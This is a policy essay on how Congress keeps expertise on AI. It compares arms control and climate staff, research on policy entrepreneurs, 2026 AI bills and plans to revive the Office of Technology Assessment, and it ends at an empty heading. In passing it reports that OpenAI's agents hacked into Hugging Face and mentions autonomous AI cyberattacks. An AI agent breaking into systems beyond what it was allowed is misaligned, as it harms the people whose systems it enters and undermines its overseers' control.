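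Jackson's most striking success in these years depended on his vote. He distrusted the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the SALT talks, and the White House let him pick a replacement, Edward Rowny. In an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny described this as one of the things Jackson received for supporting the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, also records the arrangement and calls it an unusual privilege. Perle denied that Jackson had been able to dismiss the rest of the SALT I team, according to the Digital Commonwealth summary of his interview. He was speaking at the end of six years as an assistant secretary of defense, and had reason to make both Jackson and himself look good.

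Perle also had help learning the subject. Before joining Jackson, he worked with Paul Nitze, a veteran of American nuclear policy, on the campaign for a missile defence system. Jackson's foreign policy adviser, Dorothy Fosdick, had once worked for Nitze at the State Department. When a Senate subcommittee held a closed hearing on negotiation in July 1972, Fosdick was its staff director and Perle attended as Jackson's own aide, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1972).

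The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the staff who helped Senator Ted Cruz oppose the AI Safety Institute bill in 2024. If a similar bill is introduced in 2027, they may know its weak points better than its sponsors do.

### From the Clean Air Act to the Inflation Reduction Act

According to an oral history at Bates College, Leon Billings was staff director of the Senate's pollution subcommittee from 1966 to 1978, under Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat. Billings and his Republican counterpart, Tom Jorling, led the staff work on the 1970 Clean Air Act, which created health-based national air quality standards, rules for new industrial plants, and limits on car emissions that manufacturers did not yet know how to meet.

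Billings had a reputation as the man who made the deals behind Muskie's success, according to *Remembering an Environmental and Public Health Pioneer*. He gave much of the credit to senators. In an essay on Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, Billings wrote that the senator was at the forefront as Congress moved from merely authorizing and funding agencies to taking responsibility for what they did. Jorling stresses how different the parties were, telling Guillén (2026) in *Q&A* that Republicans were leading on clean air then and now lead the opposition.

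Neither aide carried climate policy through the years after 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that global warming had begun. Billings had left the subcommittee a decade earlier. The law remained, however, and since 1970 it had listed effects on climate among the harms of air pollution. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the law's definition of an air pollutant covered greenhouse gases, so the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate them even though Congress had passed no new climate law.

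Greg Dotson comes closer to being the aide who kept the issue alive. He was the lead environmental aide to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, from 1996 to 2014, and led the staff work on Waxman's 2009 climate bill, according to the University of Oregon School of Law's *Greg Dotson*. The bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, narrowly passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it. Dotson left Congress as Waxman was retiring and became a law professor. In February 2021 he returned as Democratic chief counsel to the Senate environment committee, in time to work on the Inflation Reduction Act, the August 2022 climate and health care law.

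The Act left out the cap on emissions that was central to the 2009 bill. It relies on tax credits and spending, which suited the budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Most of the climate money was in tax credits, which were outside the jurisdiction of Dotson's committee. Congress had created the wind power credit in 1992 and renewed it many times, so that part of the policy had survived in the tax code, with an industry to defend it.

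According to Dotson's University of Oregon CV, his committee's share was $50.45 billion and seven amendments to the Clean Air Act. The money was about a seventh of the $369 billion that Democrats claimed for climate and energy. He also dealt with the Senate Parliamentarian on which provisions the budget rules allowed, and a lawyer with two decades of work on environmental bills would have been hard to replace in that role. When he retired that September, his chairman, Tom Carper of Delaware, praised his decades of service in a farewell speech (Carper 2022, *Tribute to Greg Dotson*), which can't be expected to show what the committee would have done without him.

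Dotson worked in Congress for about 20 of the 34 years between the 1988 hearings and the 2022 Act. He arrived eight years after Hansen's testimony and spent almost seven years elsewhere before the law passed. Waxman, who served in the House from 1975 to 2015, was there for the eight years before Dotson arrived, but the later gap ended only because the Senate hired Dotson back.

The aides' expertise didn't protect the Inflation Reduction Act after it passed. No Republican had voted for it, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits in a tax and spending bill. The Senate had removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from the same bill.

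### What AI has in common with these cases

| Condition | Arms control | Climate | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long careers on the subject | 16 years for Bell and 25 for Combs by 1991 | 18 years with Waxman for Dotson | Rare in Congress, whose first AI caucus dates from 2017 |
| Business that returns on a schedule | Treaties and the annual defence bill | Expiring tax credits | Only the annual defence bill |
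| Committees with a clear remit | Foreign Relations, Armed Services | Environment and Public Works, Energy and Commerce | Many; the House task force's members came from 20 |
| An agency that employs specialists | The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1999, the Pentagon | The Environmental Protection Agency | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no law behind it |

The lack of an agenda is probably the greatest disadvantage. A treaty needs 67 votes if all senators are present, so a president who wants one has to teach members of both parties about it, and those members need aides who can follow the talks. Rusten's account suggests that Congress lost knowledge as treaties became rare, even though the committees, the weapons and the danger remained. This is a reason for caution about the select committee on AI that Senator Hickenlooper wants. The committee could hire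 specialists, but they would need work that Congress has to finish each year, such as renewing a testing programme's budget or reviewing its results.

An international agreement on AI, which the British prime minister wants in 2027, could provide such an agenda if the United States joined it as a treaty. Presidents often make executive agreements instead, which don't need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

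AI differs less from arms control and climate in how people become experts. Bell and Rusten both worked at the Congressional Research Service early in their careers, and Combs came to the Senate after more than two decades in diplomacy. Rusten also spent about seven years at the National Academy of Sciences, on a committee that met Soviet scientists when the two governments had no official arms control talks. He then worked on treaties in the executive branch before joining the committee staff. A senator who wants an experienced AI aide can likewise hire from congressional support agencies, government testing institutes or universities instead of waiting 15 years for a junior legislative assistant to become one.

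The members are harder to replace. Lugar served in the Senate for 36 years and Waxman in the House for 40, and their long tenures let their aides build careers on one subject. Most members who lead on AI have been in Congress for a much shorter time, and Michael McCaul of the House AI caucus is leaving.

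## Individual policy entrepreneurs compared with standing organizations

Lugar and Waxman could work on one subject for decades because voters kept re-electing them. Most people who push AI proposals have no such security, and many have never worked in Congress. Some act more or less alone, as the lobbyist Rafe Pomerance did on climate change around 1980. Others work for think tanks, advocacy groups or companies that could continue without them. Kingdon gave policy entrepreneurs a large role in his account, and political scientists have since tried to measure whether these people change what governments do.

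### Measuring whether policy entrepreneurs matter

The best-known early attempt is Michael Mintrom's *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997). Mintrom studied school choice, the policy of letting parents pick a school instead of being assigned one by address. He surveyed education policy insiders in the 48 contiguous states by mail and used their answers to identify policy entrepreneurs promoting school choice in 26 of those states. He then ran an event history analysis, which estimates the chance each year that a state's legislature takes a step it hasn't already taken. The data cover six years (1987 to 1992), which gives at most 288 state-years, and fewer in practice because a state drops out once it has taken the step.

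Controlling for rival explanations, Mintrom found in separate analyses that legislatures were significantly more likely to consider school choice, and to approve it, where an entrepreneur was present and active. Mintrom and Vergari (1998), in *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion*, found that entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to reach their goals.

The main objection to research on policy entrepreneurs is that researchers usually start with a law that passed and then look for the person behind it. Suppose 300 proposals each have a devoted advocate and 100 have none, and 5 percent of each group become law. The advocates made no difference, but a researcher who studies only the 20 laws will find an advocate behind 15 of them and won't interview the 285 whose proposals failed. Nearly four in five published case studies of local policy entrepreneurs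 describe a success, so they seem to have this problem badly.

Mintrom's design avoids the worst of this because it includes states that never adopted school choice. But Wikisum's *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation*, a set of old study notes by an anonymous graduate student, describes a subtler version of the problem: people remember winners better than losers, so insiders could name an entrepreneur more easily in a state where the idea had succeeded. The notes also record that entrepreneurs tend to emerge where the government already seems receptive. Either effect would make entrepreneurs look more useful than they are.

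Between 2008 and 2012, local governments in New York passed at least 357 policies or resolutions on fracking (cracking underground rock to release oil and gas), nearly 50 of them in favour. Arnold's *Understanding Local Fracking Regulation* found that a municipality was significantly more likely to adopt an anti-fracking policy if a policy entrepreneur was pressing for one. Entrepreneurs who knew local politics and the subject well did better than those who didn't.

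Arnold, Nguyen Long and Gottlieb (2016), in *Social Networks and Policy Entrepreneurship*, used 931 newspaper articles to map who dealt with whom in 56 of these local disputes. Advocates on both sides did better when they had more allies. Opponents of fracking also did better when they had many connections and could bring in newcomers, while supporters did better when they had ties to a few key decision makers.

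The difference makes sense because opponents were asking towns to use their powers in a new way, while supporters mostly needed a few well-placed officials to prevent that. Congress probably works similarly, since a bill requiring AI testing would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and 41 senators could block it.

Newspapers mostly cover vocal people, so even this method will miss some entrepreneurs. *Finding, distinguishing, and understanding overlooked policy entrepreneurs* describes a fuller method, tried out on gas drilling in Pennsylvania, that identifies candidates from news coverage and then surveys them. *Theoretical Advances in the Scholarship of Policy Entrepreneurship* (2025) still lists rigorous identification as future work, after four decades of research. Entrepreneurs probably make policy adoption more likely in states and towns, though how much is still uncertain, and nobody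 seems to have done an equivalent study of Congress.

### Two AI proposals and the people who carried them

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who had co-chaired the House AI caucus, left Congress in January 2023. He won a seat in the California Senate in 2024 and in early 2025 introduced Senate Bill 813, which proposed that state-approved private organizations check the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new models, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

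The idea is older than the bill. In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Clark has since helped found Anthropic, and Hadfield has moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins. These moves did the idea no obvious harm, because anyone could read the paper. A nonprofit called Fathom later promoted the California version. Of those involved, only McNerney, as a legislator, could introduce the bill and vote on it.

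McNerney's move also brought knowledge to California from Congress, where he had led on AI since 2019. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) notes that officials who relocate may bring policy ideas to their new state. The summer's AI hacks may have helped the bill, but the legislature had finished work on it before the most famous warning of that September.

Neither of California's new AI laws includes a kill switch, which Newsom rejected when he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The kill switch proposal has survived that veto without depending on any one person. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a version in the House, and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared another in September 2026, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

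Adam Thierer has pushed in the opposite direction for longer. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission first. He wrote it at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and moved in 2022 to the R Street Institute, a think tank with a similar outlook. In May 2024 he proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" that would hold off most new AI rules, including those of the states.

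The opportunity came a year later, with the House's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Thierer testified before a House subcommittee the day before the House passed the ban. The Senate then removed it, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed it there, voted for removal.

The idea of overriding state AI laws still came back. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft Cruz was negotiating in September 2026 would do so. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on AI development, for three years. By December, Trahan's revised version let states keep stricter laws. The idea has passed one chamber and helped inspire an executive order, but it isn't law.

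It is hard to say how much of this Thierer caused, since technology companies and many Republicans wanted the same thing and others could easily have thought of a ban on state rules. His change of employer made little difference because both think tanks already agreed with him. Cruz's move to committee chairman mattered more because it let him negotiate a ban on state laws into a bill that was certain to get a vote. The proposal will lose that advantage when he gives up the chair in January 2027.

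### A resignation and a bill that already existed

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted a letter on X explaining why. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) summarizes his reasons as unsafe development and a failure to appreciate how capable AI was becoming. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days.

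Other prominent researchers had issued warnings since 2023 without moving Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes the difference to Evan Hubinger, then still an alignment lead at Anthropic, who backed Coxon within hours. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

Two days later, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motive for an AI safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that the senators might introduce it the following week. This is the strongest evidence that one person outside government changed what the Senate was doing, but it should be discounted somewhat because the sources were anonymous and negotiators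 like to present a bill as a response to an emergency. The senators also had reason enough to act without the resignation, since OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face that July.

Work on the bill began before the letter. Aides told Roll Call that it built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved out of committee in the previous Congress. The News International's claim that Coxon brought three senators together on one piece of legislation is true of Cruz at most, because Thune and Klobuchar had been working on the legislation since 2023.

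Coxon may have affected the content as well as the timing. The 2023 bill relied largely on companies' own reports and certifications. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models. It was much tougher than the 2023 bill, but three years of progress in AI could explain the change just as well.

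The effect faded quickly:

- 8 September: Coxon resigns.
- 10 September: Gold reports momentum in the Senate talks.
- 11 September: Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, has objections.
- 16 September: Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, call the window before the midterms "essentially shut".
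- 29 September: Cruz and Klobuchar confirm that the committee will do nothing before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Three weeks after the letter, Cruz told them that any markup would have to wait for the session after the election, and that the delay frustrated him.

Someone who triggers attention needs to be credible and newsworthy for a few days, while someone who carries a proposal needs text, allies and a job that lasts for years. I don't think Coxon should be faulted for having no bill of his own, because the people whose job it was to have one did. If Thune and Klobuchar had dropped theirs in 2024, senators moved by the letter would have had to start drafting from nothing three weeks before a recess. But without Coxon, the existing draft might well have stalled until something else alarmed senators.

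A trigger in one place can also draw attention to an issue in another. Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council already had a package of AI bills to which the testimony could draw attention.

### Five tests

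Individual policy entrepreneurs compete with think tanks that publish research, advocacy groups that campaign, and company policy teams that lobby for their employer. The table compares all four on five things an AI proposal needs in order to last from one peak of attention to the next. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these things for AI.

| Test | Individual | Think tank | Advocacy group | Company policy team |
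|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a departure | Only if someone else adopts the proposal | Papers stay, contacts leave | Usually, while funding lasts | Yes, though the next head may want something else |
| Has text ready | Legislators often do, others rarely | Papers more often than bills | Sometimes | Can pay lawyers to write it |
| Gets into offices | Members do; outsiders need an aide's trust | Through testimony and former aides | Through allies and public pressure | Easily |
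| Independent of funders | Varies widely | Depends on donors | Depends on donors | No |
| Changes position | Varies widely | Slowly | Slowly, as supporters may object | Quickly, if the business needs it |

Companies have the most access. In August 2026 the White House described its voluntary AI security framework to a handful of technology companies. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then had to write a letter asking to see it, and another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, went to court.

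Companies and trade groups can also act quickly. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI contacted a number of congressional offices and urged them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse writes. On the same day, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a strategy calling for mandatory national requirements. Two days after the midterms, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

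OpenAI's record shows the advantage and the danger of a policy team that can change its mind. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that rules on the most serious AI risks should be federal. Two years later it was still asking for federal rules, but also offering to support some state bills. These positions are more consistent than they look, but OpenAI was also facing a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, and a company that moves towards regulation under pressure can move back when the pressure eases. An aide who relies on its policy team in 2026 can't count on the same advice in 2029.

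Individuals can be more independent than any organization. Coxon's warning was persuasive partly because he gave up his job to make it. Think tanks and advocacy groups depend on grants and face the same suspicion as the fellowship programmes. Many individuals are no more independent, though, since legislators have campaign donors and a professor may have consulting clients.

Willingness to change position is the hardest test to judge. Arnold and colleagues treat persistence as a main difference between policy entrepreneurs and ordinary advocates, so someone who gives way easily hardly counts as an entrepreneur. But passing bills requires compromise. Cruz seems to have managed both. He kept pushing to override state laws but accepted federal power over dangerous models, which he would probably have called overreach in 2024. An advocacy group would find that kind of trade much harder if its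 donors had given money to stop it.

### Whether the organization or the person keeps the issue

The main argument for organizations is that they can keep working when AI gets little press attention. An organization can pay someone to follow the subject, keep files, and pursue a records lawsuit that takes longer than any news cycle. It can also replace a person who leaves. About 60 percent of published cases of local policy entrepreneurship involve a group rather than one person, and some scholars would call an organization a policy entrepreneur if it reliably trains staff to do the work.

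The counterargument is that organizations get things done only through individuals whom someone in office trusts. Fathom needed McNerney, and R Street's proposal needed committee chairmen. Americans for Responsible Innovation has the advantage of a co-founder, Brad Carson, who served in Congress. A think tank keeps its papers when a staff member leaves, but an aide who trusted that person may keep calling them.

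Both claims seem right to me, but at different times. When political interest in an issue is low, the salary and the files matter most, and a lone outsider without either is likely to drift into other work. Once a policy window opens, a staffer with two days to finish a draft will call someone they know. An organization can make sure that staffers know more than one of its people. Two American states that tried new approaches to protecting wetlands show why this matters. In one, the officials behind the change chose capable successors before they left, and the new approach lasted. In the other, the successor couldn't hold the coalition together, and the approach ended.

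This would be fairly easy to check for AI. A researcher could list every specific proposal in the written statements from the Senate's 2023 forums, note whether it came from an individual, a think tank, an advocacy group or a company, and see which ones anyone was still promoting in September 2026. Unlike most studies of policy entrepreneurs, this one would include failed proposals from the start.

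## Proposals to rebuild Congress's science and technology capacity

From 1974 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) allowed Congress to follow a technology for years, even while the press and most members ignored it. Its board had six senators and six House members, half from each party. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), it had nearly 150 scientists at its peak and produced about 750 reports on subjects from medicine to missile defence, most of them 100 to 300 pages long. The reports set out options without recommending one. The new Republican majority cut OTA's budget to zero in 1995. When Congress later commissioned a study of whether it needed such an office again, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) instead recommended strengthening the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the technology team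 at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and adding a small adviser's office to coordinate them and help committees hire science advisers.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA. Other laws still mention the office by name, including one about the House child care centre. Its reports survive in archives at Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, which advocates for science in government. Erica Goldman of the federation read through the reports in October 2026 to prepare a briefing for congressional staff. But the office has had no staff for three decades, so no one there can answer aides' questions about AI.

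### What the proposals would change

| Proposal | Author and date | Yearly cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology | Representative Mark Takano and four others, October 2026 | None stated; earlier requests were for $6 million | Introduced; expires on 3 January 2027 |
| Put GAO's technology team into law (Tech FUTURES Act) | National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, July 2026 | $13.4 million | Draft in search of a sponsor |
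| Create a congressional science and technology adviser (Tech CONNECT Act) | The same commission, July 2026 | None stated | Draft in search of a sponsor |
| Hire dedicated AI staff | Representative Nathaniel Moran, October 2026, for his own office; Senator John Hickenlooper, November 2026, through a select committee | One salary for Moran; none stated for the committee | Moran is hiring; the committee is only an idea |
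| Use payroll data to plan House pay | Omar Awan, March 2026 | "Minimal" | Testimony to appropriators |
| Train House staff to use AI | Wilson, March 2026 | $1 million | Testimony to appropriators |

Takano, a California Democrat, has led the effort to revive OTA since 2019. That year his bill had 51 cosponsors, one of them a Republican, and House appropriators approved $6 million, which the Senate removed. Later versions had 31 cosponsors and then 11, all Democrats. The sponsors of the new bill, H.R. 10946, include Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The bill would have the office answer questions within two weeks, report on important trends, and avoid duplicating work by GAO and CRS (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). The office's staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up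 to a year.

The previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), would have let any member request an assessment, whereas the old OTA had worked mainly for committees. It would also have let staff brief members and comment on draft bills without waiting for the board.

Six million dollars would pay for 22 people at about $268,000 each, the cost per employee implied by GAO's latest budget request. By comparison, OTA's budget peaked at $35 million in 1992, or roughly $80 million in today's money.

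Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to study national security, but its two drafts would help with AI as much as with biology. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would require GAO to keep its technology team for at least ten years, scan for important trends, and list the team's budget separately. GAO could also hire science fellows for up to two years and pay them itself. When the team writes a memo on a bill, it would have to describe similar proposals that Congress has considered and what Congress did with them. An aide who wanted to revive a licensing proposal could then get that history in writing, though probably not the private reasons why an earlier version failed.

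The $13.4 million is puzzling because the same arithmetic puts the present team's cost at about $43 million. The commission may mean it as additional money, but the draft doesn't say so, and an appropriator could treat it as a ceiling. The sum is also only an authorization, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser position that the National Academy of Public Administration proposed, under the same title. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore (by custom the majority's longest-serving senator) would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's technology team, for a renewable five-year term. The deputy would come from whichever agency the adviser did not. The office would direct questions to the right experts, answer some itself, hold monthly briefings, lend staff to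 committees and help them recruit technology specialists. It would also keep a database of science and technology fellows, which could finally show how many stay in Congress if its entries were kept up to date after the fellowships ended.

Neither draft is ready to introduce. The Tech CONNECT Act is meant to set a 90-day deadline for appointing the adviser, but it cites the wrong paragraph, so its literal text sets a deadline for removing the adviser. The funding clause in the Tech FUTURES Act refers to a date in a subsection that contains no date. The career drafters in the Offices of the Legislative Counsel would presumably catch both errors.

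Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of AI staff for every committee, but it would be low. Two specialists, one for each party, on each of the House's 20 standing committees would cost $6 million a year at salaries of $150,000, before benefits.

This year Awan asked appropriators to use existing payroll records when they set office budgets, and to test this in a limited pilot. He did not ask for higher pay, although he has testified before that the staff budget is too small. A general raise would cost much more than any of the other proposals. A 10 percent raise for every aide in members' offices would cost about $47 million a year at the median salary.

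### How well each proposal would hold on to expertise

| Proposal | Departures | Elections | New majority | Outside pay | Private funders | Slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived OTA | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| GAO team in law | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Adviser's office | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI aide in a member's office | No | No | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
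| AI aides on committees | No | Mostly | Only with posts for both parties | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher pay | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

The entries are judgements about whether each proposal would reduce a given kind of loss. None would do much about outside pay, since no congressional salary will compete with an AI company's. But higher pay could persuade some aides to stay a year or two longer, which would matter if that year included a markup. Congress would have to reserve the money for policy staff, as it did for interns, or members would probably spend it on other things. A supplement of $20,000 for one policy aide in each of the 441 House offices would cost under $9 million. Brant's finding that low pay did not drive staff out is a reason to try this on a small scale first.

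The revived OTA has a staffing weakness that its sponsors could fix. A scientist on leave for a year would go home at about the point when, according to the 2018 evaluation of TechCongress, fellows become effective. One on leave from an AI company would also have a job there to return to. Short stays are useful for bringing in current knowledge, which goes out of date anyway, but the office would also need permanent staff who remember what it had told Congress before.

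Changes of majority would threaten the adviser most. The draft lets either chamber remove the adviser by a simple resolution, so a new House majority could do it on its first day without the Senate. Congress can remove a comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution that gives a specified reason. Requiring both chambers to agree would remove most of the risk to the adviser. According to the commission's summary of the draft, the monthly briefings would be off the record, so they would leave little for later aides to use, as with the Senate's closed AI forums. The office could also deepen Congress's reliance on outsiders, because leaders of technology companies would contribute to the briefings and the office could accept unpaid staff.

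Writing the GAO team into law would give it only limited protection, because Congress can still cut its funding, as it did to close OTA, which also had its own statute. In May the House Appropriations Committee voted to give GAO $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, $200 million less than it has now, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). That would pay for about 2,280 people, nearly a third fewer than in fiscal 2026. A stopgap bill that the Senate advanced in August would keep GAO at its present budget until 11 December, according to Legis1, and the incoming Democratic majority is unlikely to want the cut. When the House proposed an even larger cut in 2025, then comptroller general Gene Dodaro warned that GAO would have to curtail its science work and stop all technical assistance to Congress, which includes commenting on draft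 AI bills.

Slowness is harder to judge because policy windows close so fast. The one that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation lasted about eight days, so an office with a two-week deadline would have answered questions asked on the first day only after the window had closed. Staff aides and GAO's specialists could have helped immediately. But the new office could have prepared in advance if it had chosen its subjects well.

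Committee AI posts look like the best value, mainly because experienced staff seem to help chairs far more than they help other established members. They would also be the easiest to lose if Congress funded them only for the majority. Combining them with the GAO memos on past bills would cover more of the table than any single proposal. The aides would know the people and the bargaining, and their successors could consult the memos.

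### Duplication, capture and cost

GAO has responded to the campaign to revive OTA by saying that its own technology team already does the work. Duffany quotes GAO's chief scientist as saying that the team could meet "almost any" congressional need in science and technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* answers that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that CRS has to cover every subject. The description of GAO fits most of the agency but not its technology team, whose reports closely resemble OTA's.

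The sponsors' better answer is that members of both parties governed OTA directly, while GAO's head is a presidential nominee. If the Senate confirmed Eric Ueland as head of GAO, he would appoint the director of the technology team under the Tech FUTURES Act, although he would have to consult committees. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute favours an independent office with its own budget line for similar reasons.

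The gap in expertise between OTA and GAO has also narrowed. Senator Charles Grassley, who sat on OTA's board and defended it in 1995, said then that 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates in relevant fields, compared with 4 percent of GAO's staff in any field. GAO's technology team now has dozens of people with PhDs. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

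The fear of partisan capture has a basis in OTA's early history. By 1977 its first director had resigned, its Republican vice chair had quit, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, and board members had their own aides working inside it. Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how OTA recovered. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

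However, OTA's independence also exposed it to political attack. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked for OTA, told Duffany that its prominent studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan later helped make it a Republican target. A revived office that studied whether AI companies can control their models would face the same danger from whichever side disliked its findings. To guard against bias, the 2023 bill would have had the office take equal numbers of requests from each party where practicable, but this might make it turn down good questions from a party that had already asked too many.

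The cost objection is weak because the sums are small. OTA never took as much as one percent of Congress's budget, and $6 million is less than a thousandth of the $7.3 billion bill that House appropriators approved in May. But a small budget doesn't protect an office from being cut. Morgan wrote in 1995 that OTA was small and "got lost in the dust" of a stampede to shrink government.

### Whether members want the advice

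The most serious objection to these proposals is that Congress already gets plenty of advice and doesn't use it. The Belfer Center at Harvard calls Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world", with hearings, support agencies and the National Academies to draw on, but still finds it short of capacity on emerging technologies. Kosar thinks Congress could create more support offices if it wanted to, but doesn't seem to want to.

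Goldman, who supports the new bill, concedes much of this. She believes OTA closed because too few members ever used it. Drawing on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, she argues that advice influences decisions only when people find it credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to a choice they face now), and that efforts to improve one usually harm the others. OTA took most of a decade to become credible and legitimate, and it never became salient.

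If OTA closed for lack of users, as she argues, its successor can survive by serving ordinary members quickly. If it closed because a majority wanted a smaller Congress, as Morgan argues, better service would not have saved it. The Republicans of 1995 also cut committee and caucus staff, which supports Morgan's explanation. Yet CRS, which answers requests from any member, survived the same budget. Having hundreds of users probably makes an office harder to close, even if it can't guarantee the office's survival.

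In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) offer some evidence on committees' demand for expertise. They coded 21,830 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 by whether each one examined a problem, an existing programme or a proposed solution. Proposed solutions were the subject of 44 percent of all hearings, but only 31 percent of hearings on science and technology. The science and technology share fell by about four percentage points with each new Congress, by far the steepest drop of any subject. Committees that seldom examine specific proposals have less use for someone who can judge whether a proposal would work.

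The trend is rough. It rests on only 309 science and technology hearings, and a steady fall of four points per Congress over 20 Congresses would total 76 points, which is hardly possible with an average of 31. The decline must have been uneven, and a single slope can't show whether it came before or after OTA closed. The data also end long before Congress began debating AI bills.

Supporters reply that staff say they want more help. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella 2023) reports that in a 2016 survey, 81 percent of senior staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone would tell a surveyor that expertise doesn't matter. The number of questions that offices send to CRS is better evidence, and it suggests that they want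 quick, private help more than 200-page reports.

The members who campaign for a new office tend to have more technical training than their colleagues. Bill Foster is a physicist, as is former member Rush Holt, who repeatedly tried to restore OTA's budget. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI. In the sponsors' joint announcement, Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten says he can't judge cybersecurity as well as he can judge energy technologies. People who know one technical field well are quick to notice what they don't know about another, so the members who most need the office may be the least likely to consult it.

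The events of 2026 have probably raised demand for technical expertise in Congress, at least for now. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that lobbyists for AI companies have been offering members draft bills, one of which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An aide who receives that draft needs to know whether anyone could prove such a risk before the harm occurred. Industry lobbyists are easy to find, since the six largest technology firms together employ one for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026).

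If demand rises and falls with public attention, the best time to found an office is during a peak, and the hardest task is giving members a reason to keep consulting it afterwards. The GAO draft has one modest measure for this, a notice to every member at the start of each Congress listing the subjects the team can analyse. Regular annual work, like that which sustained arms control expertise, would be more effective.

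### AI tools as a substitute

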